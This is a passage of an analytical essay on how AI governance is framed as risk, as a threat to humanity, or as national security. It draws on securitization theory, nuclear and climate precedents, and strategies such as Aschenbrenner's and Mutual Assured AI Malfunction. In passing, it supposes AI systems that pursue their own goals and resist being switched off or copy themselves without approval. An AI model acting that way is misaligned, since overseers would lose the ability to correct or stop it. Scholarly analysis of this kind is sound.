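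The coding depends on judgement too, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report no check on whether a second coder would have made the same choices. They class the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction as threat language, although its signatories wrote of "mitigating" a "risk". They class three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, as risk language, although one of these warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The clearest difference is that the scientists also recommended research and an international governance regime, whereas the Center's sentence made no specific recommendation, but another coder could easily have put both in the same category.

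Researchers also use different categories. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, a study of 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025, found patterns of opportunity, risk and control. It has no separate category for threats, and its "risk" category covers biased algorithms, lost jobs and disinformation, which legislatures routinely debate without treating them as matters of survival. Even a careful word count cannot show that an audience accepted a claim, which Buzan and colleagues require for securitization.

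Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. This shows a weakness in riskification by executive order, because a new president can end it without the vote in Congress needed to repeal a statute.

### Reporting and registration

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use the order to argue that much of AI policy needs no securitization. The order required developers of models above a certain threshold to tell the government how they trained the models and how the models performed in tests. Drug companies and aircraft makers have long had to report similar information. But the researchers think somebody would probably have to securitize AI before a government or an international agency could register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability.

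Their own comparisons make this line less clear. Besides collecting reports, drug regulators in most countries must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it, and aviation authorities certify each airliner design before it carries passengers. These are routine forms of registration, monitoring and control. A legislature could plausibly require a licence to sell frontier AI on the same basis.

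Control becomes extraordinary when it extends beyond the sale of AI systems. A rule covering every capable system would have to include models that laboratories train but never release, and copies of open-weight models on private machines. Officials would need to know what was running in other people's data centres and perhaps in their homes. Voters might well refuse such inspection unless they believed the danger was extreme. So the researchers are probably right that the most complete form of control would exceed ordinary politics, but their examples suggest that ordinary politics can go further than they claim.

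The reporting duty was less ordinary than the comparison with medicines implies. It looked like normal regulation, but its legal basis was a security power. Biden imposed it without a vote in Congress, using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want governments to address AI's dangers within existing policy, so that over the years riskification gives way to politicization and people can bargain over AI as they do over transport or energy, instead of treating it as a special risk. They admit that rivalry between states makes this hard, because such a shift requires trust between countries and shared standards for managing the risks.

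### What regulators mean by "safety"

Shared standards require agreement on what their terms mean. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, doubt that the EU, the United States and China agree on the meaning of "safety" and "risk", even though officials in all three use the words constantly. Their evidence comes from word networks they built from official texts of 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the Biden order that Trump later revoked.

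To build a network, they moved a window fifteen words wide through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. Common words will often meet by accident, so they used a score called normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two terms meet with how often chance would bring them together:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. Suppose there are 1,000 windows, with "safety" in 100, "health" in 100, and both in 50. By chance, about 10 windows would contain both. The score is log₂(5) divided by −log₂(0.05), or roughly 0.54. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together no more often than chance predicts, and 1 means they only ever appear together.

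Guo and Zhang dropped the weak links and then measured each term's position in two ways. Degree centrality is the share of other terms that a term is linked to, and they take a high value as a sign of what a government thinks it is governing. Eigenvector centrality is high when a term is linked to other well-connected terms, and they use it to find the mechanisms through which a government acts.

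| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | high risk (0.367), AI system (0.327) | risk (0.388), AI (0.367), right (0.367) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286), AI (0.245) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455), notified body (0.451), quality management (0.451) | education (0.437), employment (0.401), finance (0.401) | generated content (0.484), labelling (0.460), content (0.421) |
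| Closest neighbours of "safety" | health (0.517), security (0.319) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |

On one reading, the EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States treats it as a system that may fail, and China treats it as a service that produces content. In the EU, a "high risk" system has to go through a conformity assessment, sometimes by a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to inspect products. In the United States, each sector, such as education, employment or banking, deals with its own failures. In China, officials want the content not to disturb social stability. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official can move from one to the other without changing words.

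Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same terms for different things, a condition they call "structural incommensurability". If they are right, a summit where everyone endorses "AI safety" may settle very little. A Chinese regulator could not learn from an American certificate of robustness whether a chatbot's answers might cause unrest.

The American part of this finding rests on very little text. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only fifteen windows, and a single mention of a word can produce that many, so the claim that American officials understand safety as robustness seems to depend on one use of each word. "Finance", supposedly central to how the United States governs AI, occurs six times. The European result is better supported. "Health" appears in 975 windows, and 715 of them also contain "safety", though this is partly because the AI Act often lists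 health, safety and fundamental rights together. In the Chinese texts, "stability" appears in 135 windows, nearly all of them alongside *anquan*.

The conclusion is also stronger than it needs to be. A developer that wants to sell one model in several markets has to answer several sets of questions about it. This is costly, but trade negotiators have dealt with similar problems for cars and medicines. Guo and Zhang themselves caution that policy texts describe an ideal and may not match what officials do.

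They also assume that all three powers have securitized AI, and ask only why the results differ. But certificates, sector rules, content labels and filing requirements are not exceptional measures. By Corry's definitions, most of the measures they found are riskification or plain regulation, which suggests that governments had written a good deal of AI policy this way before anyone advised it.

### How far risk can spread

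Some critics doubt that riskification is the gentler option. An emergency can end, for example when the army withdraws or the police arrest the cell, but a risk has no such end point and no particular suspects. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, drawing on Aradau and van Munster's *Governing terrorism through risk* (2007), concede that risk language can spread a vague insecurity through public and private life until people start to monitor their own behavior. If a terrorist cell is using a chatbot to design a virus, the police need to read that cell's conversations. But a cautious regulator who thinks anyone might do so could ask companies to check every user's identity and scan every conversation, with no clear point at which to stop.

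*Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) argues that riskification is no less troubling than securitization. Leaders declare threats in public, whereas specialists often manage risks with little public attention, much as the Paris School would expect. Rhinard and colleagues found governments presenting risk-oriented security measures as "business as usual".

Barquet and colleagues looked for these effects in four cities that face flooding: Dordrecht in the Netherlands, Halmstad in Sweden, and Stavanger and Bergen in Norway. They read local plans and interviewed officials and outside experts. The cities organised the work differently, but the researchers concluded that riskification had depoliticized climate change in all four. Officials modelled, measured and monitored, but overlooked the wider social questions.

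Experts may also choose which risks count. In the Netherlands, Mees and Surian studied 19 national policy documents and interviewed seven policymakers and specialists. They found riskification in policy on water but not on heat or drought. Dutch engineers have worked to prevent floods for generations and have strong institutions for doing so. Policymakers paid most attention to buildings and public space, and neglected health care and the needs of the people most at risk. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. It might test whether models can help people work with viruses, because scientists know how to design such a test, and neglect harms to workers or voters that are harder to measure.

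Supporters of regulation can answer the charge about surveillance fairly well. A precaution's reach depends on whom the law binds. A legislature can require a small number of developers to test models before release without also requiring scans of conversations, which would affect everyone who uses a chatbot. Treating AI as a risk does not oblige officials to keep it secret, so citizens can read the rule and challenge it in court. The evidence from the four cities fits this reply. Barquet and colleagues raise the possibility of measures to control whole populations, but they mainly found technocratic planning and a lack of urgency.

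The charge of depoliticization is harder to answer, because it describes what happened in the cities. Hansen and Nissenbaum called this problem technification, and publishing the rules doesn't solve it. Unless the law leaves the acceptable level of risk to elected officials, experts will decide it when they set the threshold.

### Whether routine regulation is fast enough

Barquet and colleagues also warn that a technocratic approach with little urgency may hold back the new strategies needed to address climate change. AI changes far faster than the climate does. Developers release new frontier models every few months, while a law can take years to pass and years more to come into force. A safety margin that looked generous when officials drafted it may be gone by the time the law takes effect. If AI speeds up AI research, the gap between development and regulation will widen.

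Regulators can act quickly when a legislature has given them the power in advance. In March 2019, aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, without needing a new law or declaring a threat to national survival. An AI regulator with a similar power could order a company to withdraw a model on the day it identified a danger. It would also know more about the model than an emergency official without records, because developers would have been filing test results for years. The government would need such routine reports to detect an emergency in the first place.

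The same case shows the limits of that reply. The regulators had certified the aircraft, and they acted only after 346 people had died. Aviation became safe largely by learning from terrible but limited accidents. Nobody can learn in this way from a virus that kills a large part of the population. For dangers on that scale, regulation has to work before the first accident, when there is little evidence and companies can plausibly say that the danger is speculative. Precaution is meant for this situation, but a legislature has to be willing to accept its drawbacks.

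The Netherlands has a flood protection law, a commissioner to carry it out and a fund of roughly €1.25 billion a year until 2032, all of which operate whether or not there has been a flood recently. But as Mees and Surian recount, the present system followed the river floods of 1993 and 1995, which came decades after the first great Delta works of the 1950s.

It may take alarm to get routine regulation started. Methmann and Rothe (2012), in *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, found that apocalyptic talk about the climate led mostly to risk management and rarely to exceptional measures. They argue that the everyday politics of risk depends on larger claims of catastrophe, which make its modelling and monitoring seem legitimate. Something similar may have happened with AI. Biden signed his executive order on AI, which set thresholds and required test reports, five months after several hundred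 scientists and executives had warned of extinction. The warning may not have caused the order, but anyone who wants AI regulated as a risk has reason to want others to keep describing it as a threat.

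## The case for treating AI as a threat to humanity

Some people who describe AI as a threat to human survival want the most powerful governments to restrain themselves, perhaps by halting work on the most capable systems. They doubt that a government would give up so much if it treated AI as a routine regulatory problem, like faulty medical devices, so they hope people will come to defend humanity as they already defend their own countries. This is securitization with humanity as the referent object, and the Copenhagen School has tried to explain why it rarely works.

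### Why states hold loyalty better than humanity does

In 1998 Buzan and colleagues sorted referent objects by scale, with individuals at the bottom, humankind at the top, and states, nations and other limited groups in a "middle level" where most security politics takes place. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, give two reasons for this. Groups at the middle level can easily present each other as threats, and anyone who speaks for a single person or for the whole species has trouble finding an audience. Before 1914, British politicians could point to new German battleships as proof of hostile intent, and German politicians could point to British ones. The rivalry also strengthened each country's sense of being a "we". Someone who speaks for humanity has no rival human group to present as a threat and no parliament of humankind to address.

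Buzan and Wæver use the term macrosecuritization for securitization on a scale above the state. A successful one organises many smaller security claims under a larger one. During the Cold War, for example, a government fighting local guerrillas could present them as one front in a worldwide struggle and ask a superpower for weapons. The "war on terror" worked similarly after 2001. But both had human enemies, which a claim made on behalf of everyone cannot have. Lewis-Jones's *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* quotes a passage in which Buzan and Wæver mention attempts to rally humankind against nuclear annihilation and environmental damage. They conclude that the global level "has rarely been able to compete with the middle-scale", though they allow that this could change.

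AI might be easier to present as a security threat than pollution, which Wæver thought a poor fit for security thinking because it usually has no hostile will behind it. An AI system that pursued its own goals and resisted being switched off would look much more like an enemy than carbon dioxide does. Those who want to securitize AI on humanity's behalf often cast superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, as the hostile outsider that a security argument normally needs. Their case is harder to make because a foreign government building the same technology is a more familiar enemy.

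### Sears's theory of failure

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, made the most sustained attempt to explain why states don't act against dangers to the whole species. He defended his dissertation on the subject at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to a tribute by Lecavalier and Stiles (2023).

Sears called the problem "macrosecuritization failure". Under Sears's definition, it occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue, such as a physicist who helped to build the atomic bomb, presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states fail to respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger".

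No world government exists to speak for humanity or protect it, so Sears gave the leading role to the great powers, as both the main securitizing actors and the audience whose agreement matters most. Scientists, campaigners and voters can influence the outcome only by persuading a great power. The great powers are a much smaller audience than the publics and parliaments the Copenhagen School usually had in mind, and most of the world's population has no vote in choosing that audience.

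Sears argues that two accounts of the same danger compete within each great power. In the "humanity" narrative, the technology itself is the threat, humanity needs protection, and governments should respond with cooperation, mutual restraint and limits on their own sovereignty. In the "national" narrative, the threat is a rival who might get the technology first, and the response is to build faster and deter attack. A government can't easily follow both. If it opens its laboratories to foreign inspectors, it gives up the secrecy that might have kept it ahead.

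Sears proposed three variables to explain which narrative prevails:

- **The stability of the distribution of power.** A government that expects its position to last can afford to accept limits. If a rival is rising quickly, or one side has just acquired a decisive weapon, restraint looks like surrender.
- **Domestic securitizing actors.** Armed forces, ministries, companies and scientists all try to persuade the state, and some have far more influence and money than others. Many also have an interest in the result.
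- **Leaders' beliefs and perceptions.** Two presidents who receive the same briefing may disagree about whether the weapon or the rival is more frightening.

When these conditions favour the national narrative, Sears concluded, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the existential threat and macrosecuritization fails.

### From the atomic bomb to AI

His first main case is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, from 1942 to 1946. Some scientists on the American bomb project wanted an agreement with the Soviet Union before an arms race began. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a plan to the United Nations and told delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". Lewis-Jones (2025) uses the line as an epigraph in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*. Under the plan, an international authority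 would have controlled all dangerous atomic work, with no veto to protect states that broke the rules. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working.

The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first. It had no reason to trust a rival that would keep its monopoly until then, and American officials saw no reason to disarm before they could inspect Soviet laboratories. All three of Sears's variables made failure more likely. The war had upset the balance of power, soldiers and officials had more influence than the scientists, and neither Harry Truman nor Joseph Stalin trusted the other. Governments did eventually agree on test bans and on limits to the spread of nuclear weapons, as *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) recounts, but by then the superpowers had built large arsenals.

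The forum post *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, which summarises a journal article that builds on Sears, points out that people in the 1940s also disagreed about whether the atomic bomb endangered all of humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. The disagreement was understandable, because in 1946 the United States had only a handful of bombs and nobody had built a hydrogen bomb. The post suggests that the same may be true of AI. If so, people will find it easiest to agree on the danger after companies and armies have come to depend on the technology.

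Sears's second case, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, is more encouraging. In the middle of the Cold War, its members agreed not to develop, produce or acquire biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal nuclear forces by then, so neither expected biological weapons to change the balance. President Richard Nixon had already renounced the American programme in 1969. Few generals fought to keep weapons that might infect their own troops. A chapter from the Hoover Institution warns that weapons designed to attack people with particular DNA would undermine one of Nixon's three reasons for renouncing biological weapons. Restraint may therefore have depended on biological weapons being of little use, which is not how governments see AI.

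The convention also had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. It is hard to say that the states' response neutralized the danger by Sears's own standard.

Sears's third case is AI from 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a widely read warning about the technology. Sears treated AI as another failure, in which states had come to see the technology mainly as a source of national supremacy. He finished before the release of ChatGPT and the extinction statement of 2023, so his work cannot show whether they changed anything. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and little sign of an arms control agreement. That fits Sears's expectation,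 but a lack of agreement would also fit the simpler explanation that many officials don't believe AI could end humanity.

Writers on AI have drawn two very different models from the atomic case. Some want to revive the idea of international control, while others borrow from the system of deterrence that followed when control failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 proposal in which credible threats of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure would help rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully.

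Lewis-Jones argues that deterrence is itself a form of securitization, and that it crowds out the attempt to protect humanity. Each nuclear state presents its rival as a threat to its existence and treats its own weapons as protection, until the danger of a war that could destroy both comes to seem normal. On this view, governments that settled into mutual deterrence over AI would have made a decision about the threat to humanity, rather than postponed one.

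### The scientists' statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, have produced some of the clearest securitizing moves on behalf of humanity. They bring together scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. In March 2024 the participants met in Beijing and likened the coordination needed on AI to the scientific and diplomatic contacts that had helped prevent nuclear war. They proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called AI safety a global public good and asked states to prepare jointly for emergencies.

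These statements have most of the elements of a macrosecuritization. The speakers are experts, they describe a danger to humanity as a whole, and they offer a way to avoid it. Because scientists from both rival powers signed, it is harder to dismiss "humanity" as a cover for American or Chinese interests. The proposed measures are less clearly extraordinary, since a government could enforce many of the red lines through licences and tests. This helps to explain why Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classed the statements they studied as risk language.

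The scientists are in a similar position to the physicists of the 1940s. The scientists can explain the danger and suggest a treaty, but neither group of signatories can commit its government to anything. If Sears was right about domestic actors, the scientists need more powerful allies in Washington and Beijing, but the companies and defence ministries best placed to help have reasons to keep building AI.

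### Why a halt might be easier than climate action

Some supporters of a moratorium on advanced AI think they have a better chance than climate campaigners did. Corry explained in 2012 that climate change is hard to securitize because the harm is spread over decades, no single measure would end it, and the remedy is a slow change in how whole societies live. A moratorium, by contrast, would be a simple measure that governments could adopt quickly.

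A halt to training more capable AI models would restrict far fewer people than cutting carbon emissions, which affects nearly everyone who heats a home, drives a car or raises cattle. Only a small number of organisations can afford to train the most capable models, and if they stopped, people could go on using the existing ones. Supporters of a halt add that the heads of several AI companies have said publicly that their products might cause human extinction. Oil companies never made such an admission about fossil fuels, so AI companies would find it more awkward to deny the danger later.

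The comparison with the Baruch plan is also encouraging in one respect. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, so any agreement had to deal with an existing advantage, whereas nobody has built superintelligence yet. If neither side can be sure of winning the race to build it, both might prefer that nobody does, especially if they fear that it could make their nuclear deterrents useless. A government that saw a rival about to gain such a weapon might attack first, which gives every nuclear power a reason to want an agreement. Proposing, drafting and negotiating the Baruch plan took only about a year.

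This argument is stronger on whether a halt would be practical than on whether governments would accept one. The small number of developers makes them easier to inspect, but each has a lot to lose and good access to politicians. The leading country would still be giving up its lead, even if nobody had won the race yet. Governments would also have to keep tightening the halt, because programmers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing power. Inspectors would have to watch smaller data centres each year, or governments would have to restrict research as well.

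Corry's points about climate also apply to what happens after the announcement. A government can ban a training run quickly, but it would have to maintain the ban until somebody showed how to build the forbidden system safely, and nobody knows how long that would take. This matters to citizens because an emergency measure with no agreed end can become a permanent way of governing.

### Who speaks for humanity?

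Besides explaining past failures, Sears proposed "existential security" in a 2020 article. This policy framework would put the survival of humankind first, as national security puts the state first. Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry, the scholar who developed the idea of riskification, examine the proposal in *Existential security* (2023). They credit Sears with bringing an explicit theory of security into a field that had mostly taken the word for granted, but they question each part of the move he recommended.

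When AI is framed as a threat to humanity, the referent object is humanity as a whole. This makes it easy to overlook how unequally people cause extreme dangers and suffer from them. The category of humanity also has an ugly history, since Europeans often classed colonised peoples as "savages" who belonged to nature more than to humankind. A few companies in a few countries create most of the danger from AI, so a warning that "we" have built something we can't control spreads responsibility to billions of people who had no part in building it.

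Hobson and Corry also object that Sears substitutes risks for threats. Since risks have no clear end point, a government that treats them as urgently as threats can claim emergency powers over almost anything that might contribute to a catastrophe. They call the result "total risk-security".

Hobson and Corry also doubt whether the language of security can be moved to a global scale at all. Sears thought its logic stays the same whatever people are trying to protect. Hobson and Corry reply that Wæver took that logic from the national security institutions that grew up around 1940 and from the Cold War, so it carries assumptions about sovereign states, enemies and exceptional powers. Declaring humanity a security object may bring those assumptions along, including the idea of a sovereign who decides for everyone. No such sovereign exists, so the strongest states would probably take on the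 role.

Hobson and Corry fear that existential security would be the work of "a global security elite" that acts within existing hierarchies and presents its own interests as those of humankind. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some support to this fear, because it recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids the weapons to its other members. A moratorium on AI could similarly leave the United States and China with the strongest existing models while stopping everyone else from catching up.

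### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is their main example of where this thinking may lead. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had been easy to make from common materials. Any angry person with a workshop could then have destroyed a city, and among billions of people a few would have done so.

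Bostrom argues that if the urn contains such a ball, civilisation could survive only with much stronger global governance and much better means of stopping individuals before they act. He sketches an extreme version in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, software examines the recordings, and officials send help or police when the software detects something suspicious. Hobson and Corry call this planetary surveillance and "pre-emptive global micro-policing", and regard it as the most dramatic result of accepting security logic uncritically.

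Bostrom's argument is conditional, since he did not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, and he discussed the danger that a government would abuse mass surveillance. More importantly, the need for surveillance in his example comes from how many people could cause the disaster, not from the choice of humanity as the referent object. If anyone could destroy a city, a government that cared only about its own citizens would have the same reason to watch everyone. Training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, so inspectors could monitor those sites without watching private homes.

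That reply will weaken as the technology spreads. People can copy a trained model onto a drive, and a capability that needs a large data centre today may need far less equipment later. Anyone worried about surveillance therefore has some reason to favour limiting a few developers early over limiting everyone later. Hobson and Corry would still ask who gets to set those early limits.

The charge of inequality can also be answered, though the answer depends on how states write the rules. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects all life on land. They gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and later set up a fund to help them pay. They accepted that the danger was common but divided the work according to wealth. They did this without a world state or emergency powers, so the protocol is a good model for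 a treaty but a doubtful example of securitization.

### What counts as survival

Another problem with speaking for humanity is that people don't agree on what its survival means. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) examine Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which much of the field still uses. It covers both human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's potential for a desirable future. In Bostrom's fuller account, one way to lose that potential is to stop short of "technological maturity". Cremer and Kemp point out that, under this account, a world in which people live equitably and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe.

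Under that definition, a permanent halt to AI could be the disaster that policy is supposed to prevent. Two people could sign the same warning about existential risk, one hoping to stop superintelligence and the other hoping to make sure it arrives safely. The shared phrase would hide a disagreement that voters might care about more than anything else in the debate.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's dominant approach rests on values most people don't hold. It combines the view that we should maximise total well-being, the hope that humans will give way to enhanced or digital successors, and the belief that effects on the far future matter most. In one survey they cite, only 23.6 percent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes the first view. A 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association found that 90 percent were male. These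 numbers do little to weaken warnings of extinction, because people can want humanity to survive without holding any of these beliefs, and Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction. Their evidence is a stronger objection to letting the same small group decide which future humanity should protect.

They also describe a "response risk", the possibility that measures against a catastrophe will do more harm than good. To reduce it, they want researchers to study the danger of extinction separately from questions about the ideal future, and they want ordinary people to help decide which risks are worth taking. Citizens' assemblies could be one way to involve them. But the proposal fits poorly with Sears's theory, in which the agreement that matters is between a few great powers. Even a public that had debated the question carefully might have no way to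 bind a foreign government.

### How far the evidence supports Sears

Besides his three main cases, Sears looked more briefly at others, including the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, climate change and the loss of species. There are about ten cases in all, and several overlap. Four concern nuclear weapons, and the same few governments appear in most of them. With so little variety, it is difficult to tell which of his three variables explains the outcomes.

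Scholars also disagree about which cases succeeded, partly because they have no agreed measure of success. Efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons look like a partial success, since far fewer countries have the bomb than many experts expected in the 1960s. But Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, judge that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. They find the existing explanations for these failures unconvincing and look for a different one in how people think about time, because calling something an existential threat means saying that humanity's time may run out.

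Sears's definition of success makes the difficulty worse. The Copenhagen School counts securitization as successful if the audience accepts it, but Sears also required states to do enough to reduce the danger. In the national narrative, states by definition pursue an advantage over their rivals instead of restraining themselves together, so the finding that macrosecuritization fails when this narrative prevails is nearly true by definition. A better test would be to classify the narratives from speeches and budgets before anyone knew the outcome, and then check whether they predicted it.

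Nobody can say what response to AI would be enough, because that depends on how hard advanced systems prove to control. If they prove easy to control, governments that did very little will have done enough, and Sears's third case will not have been a failure. Even a treaty that looked like a major success may have been far too weak if the systems prove uncontrollable. Guo and Zhang add that securitization theory offers little insight into how governments turn an accepted threat into working rules.

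The theory better explains the timing of agreements. Rivalry alone can't explain the failures, because governments concluded the Biological Weapons Convention, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol during the Cold War, while the attempt to control atomic energy collapsed soon after the great powers had fought as allies. Sears's emphasis on the stability of power fits this record better. The superpowers could bargain once they were roughly equal, but in 1946 the United States had a new weapon and the Soviet Union was rushing to match it. The United States and China are closer to the situation in 1946, because leaders in both countries think AI may decide which of them is stronger.

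Lewis-Jones draws a different lesson from the nuclear record, which is that existential security will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security. Campaigners would then try to persuade the American and Chinese governments that an uncontrolled AI system would kill their own citizens too, instead of asking them to put humanity first. The Biological Weapons Convention suggests that this can work when a weapon offers little advantage. But with AI, a government that fears for the nation's survival may decide that its safest course is to build the most powerful system before anyone else does.

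## The case for treating AI as a matter of national security

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that superintelligence is a matter of national security "and the United States must win". Others have since adopted parts of his argument, including some who agree with him about the danger but want a very different response.

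### Winning the race

Aschenbrenner argues that a country that developed superintelligence one to three years before its rivals could gain a military advantage like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition beat it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He thinks a much shorter lead in superintelligence could have a similar effect because superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists. The advantage might even defeat nuclear deterrence, he thinks, for example through sensors that locate submarines and tiny drones that sabotage missiles before launch.

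He didn't assume that the United States would get there first. China could already make adequate AI chips, and it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. American companies had better algorithms, but their security was so poor that he expected China to steal them.

In his account, a lead also makes AI safer. Developers might need to stop for six months during very rapid progress to check that they can still control their systems. A country could pause that long if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. He calls an international safety treaty "fanciful" because a government that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. He argues that the nuclear cuts of the 1980s were more stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and had little to gain by cheating. He would approach China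 only once an American victory was clear, offering non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on its AI.

In another essay, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take charge of the most advanced AI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thinks only a state can do this, because a private company probably can't protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from a determined foreign intelligence service. Protecting them takes strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection for data centres. A company also can't make its competitors slow down when a system looks dangerous.

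Critics of security framing tend to overlook Aschenbrenner's argument about democracy. He writes that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, a chief executive should not command it, just as one should not command nuclear missiles. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test, probably a reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. He also points out that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials this time. That would be a weak check, because senators can approve a director without the public knowing what the director's staff are building, and Aschenbrenner's plan for protecting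 the model weights depends on secrecy.

### A crash programme or a stalemate

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a similar proposal, recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. Congress had created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. All 12 members approved the report, which listed this recommendation first among 32. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the system that determines which orders manufacturers must fill first.

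Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". He expected the government to work through contracts with AI companies, but said the commission had largely left the method to the executive branch. The recommendation's two specific steps concern money and supplies, and neither would help anyone control the resulting system. Later writers tried to add the missing details. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, warned that foreign spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and examined how to secure a national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposed seven features to reduce the risks if the government took direct control.

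In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also call for "a national security lens" but reject a Manhattan Project. They count rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems as threats to national security. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement less than two years earlier. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

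One objection to an American crash programme is that China would detect it. Satellites could easily spot a huge computing site in the desert, and the Chinese government would have reason to fear it. If the Americans lost control of their system, China would be in danger along with everyone else, and if they kept control, China would be at the mercy of a far stronger rival. So China's best move might be to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

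Hendrycks and colleagues think this danger could keep the peace, a result they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government that feared a rival's project could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Since sabotage is much easier than defence, no government could expect to complete a bid for dominance, so each would have a reason not to start one.

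This depends on governments being able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots. A mistake could start a war, so Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections, agreed steps for escalation and data centres far from cities. They also propose that citizens' assemblies vote on the values AI systems should follow, but no government could put a covert attack on a foreign laboratory to a public vote beforehand.

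Hendrycks and colleagues also disagree with Aschenbrenner about what a state can protect. They consider security against a rival superpower "implausible", partly because Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Removing them would send talent abroad and weaken the industry the policy was meant to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for keeping weights away from terrorists and disloyal employees. If they are right, the case for a national project loses one of its main arguments, since even the government couldn't guarantee that the United States would keep its lead.

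### When protecting one country protects others

People who care mainly about humanity may still have a reason to treat AI first as a matter of national security. A state already has agencies, budgets and legal powers, so it can act before anyone has negotiated a treaty. Aschenbrenner uses Covid to show how suddenly a state can act. In late February 2020 many American officials were still dismissing the virus, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP.

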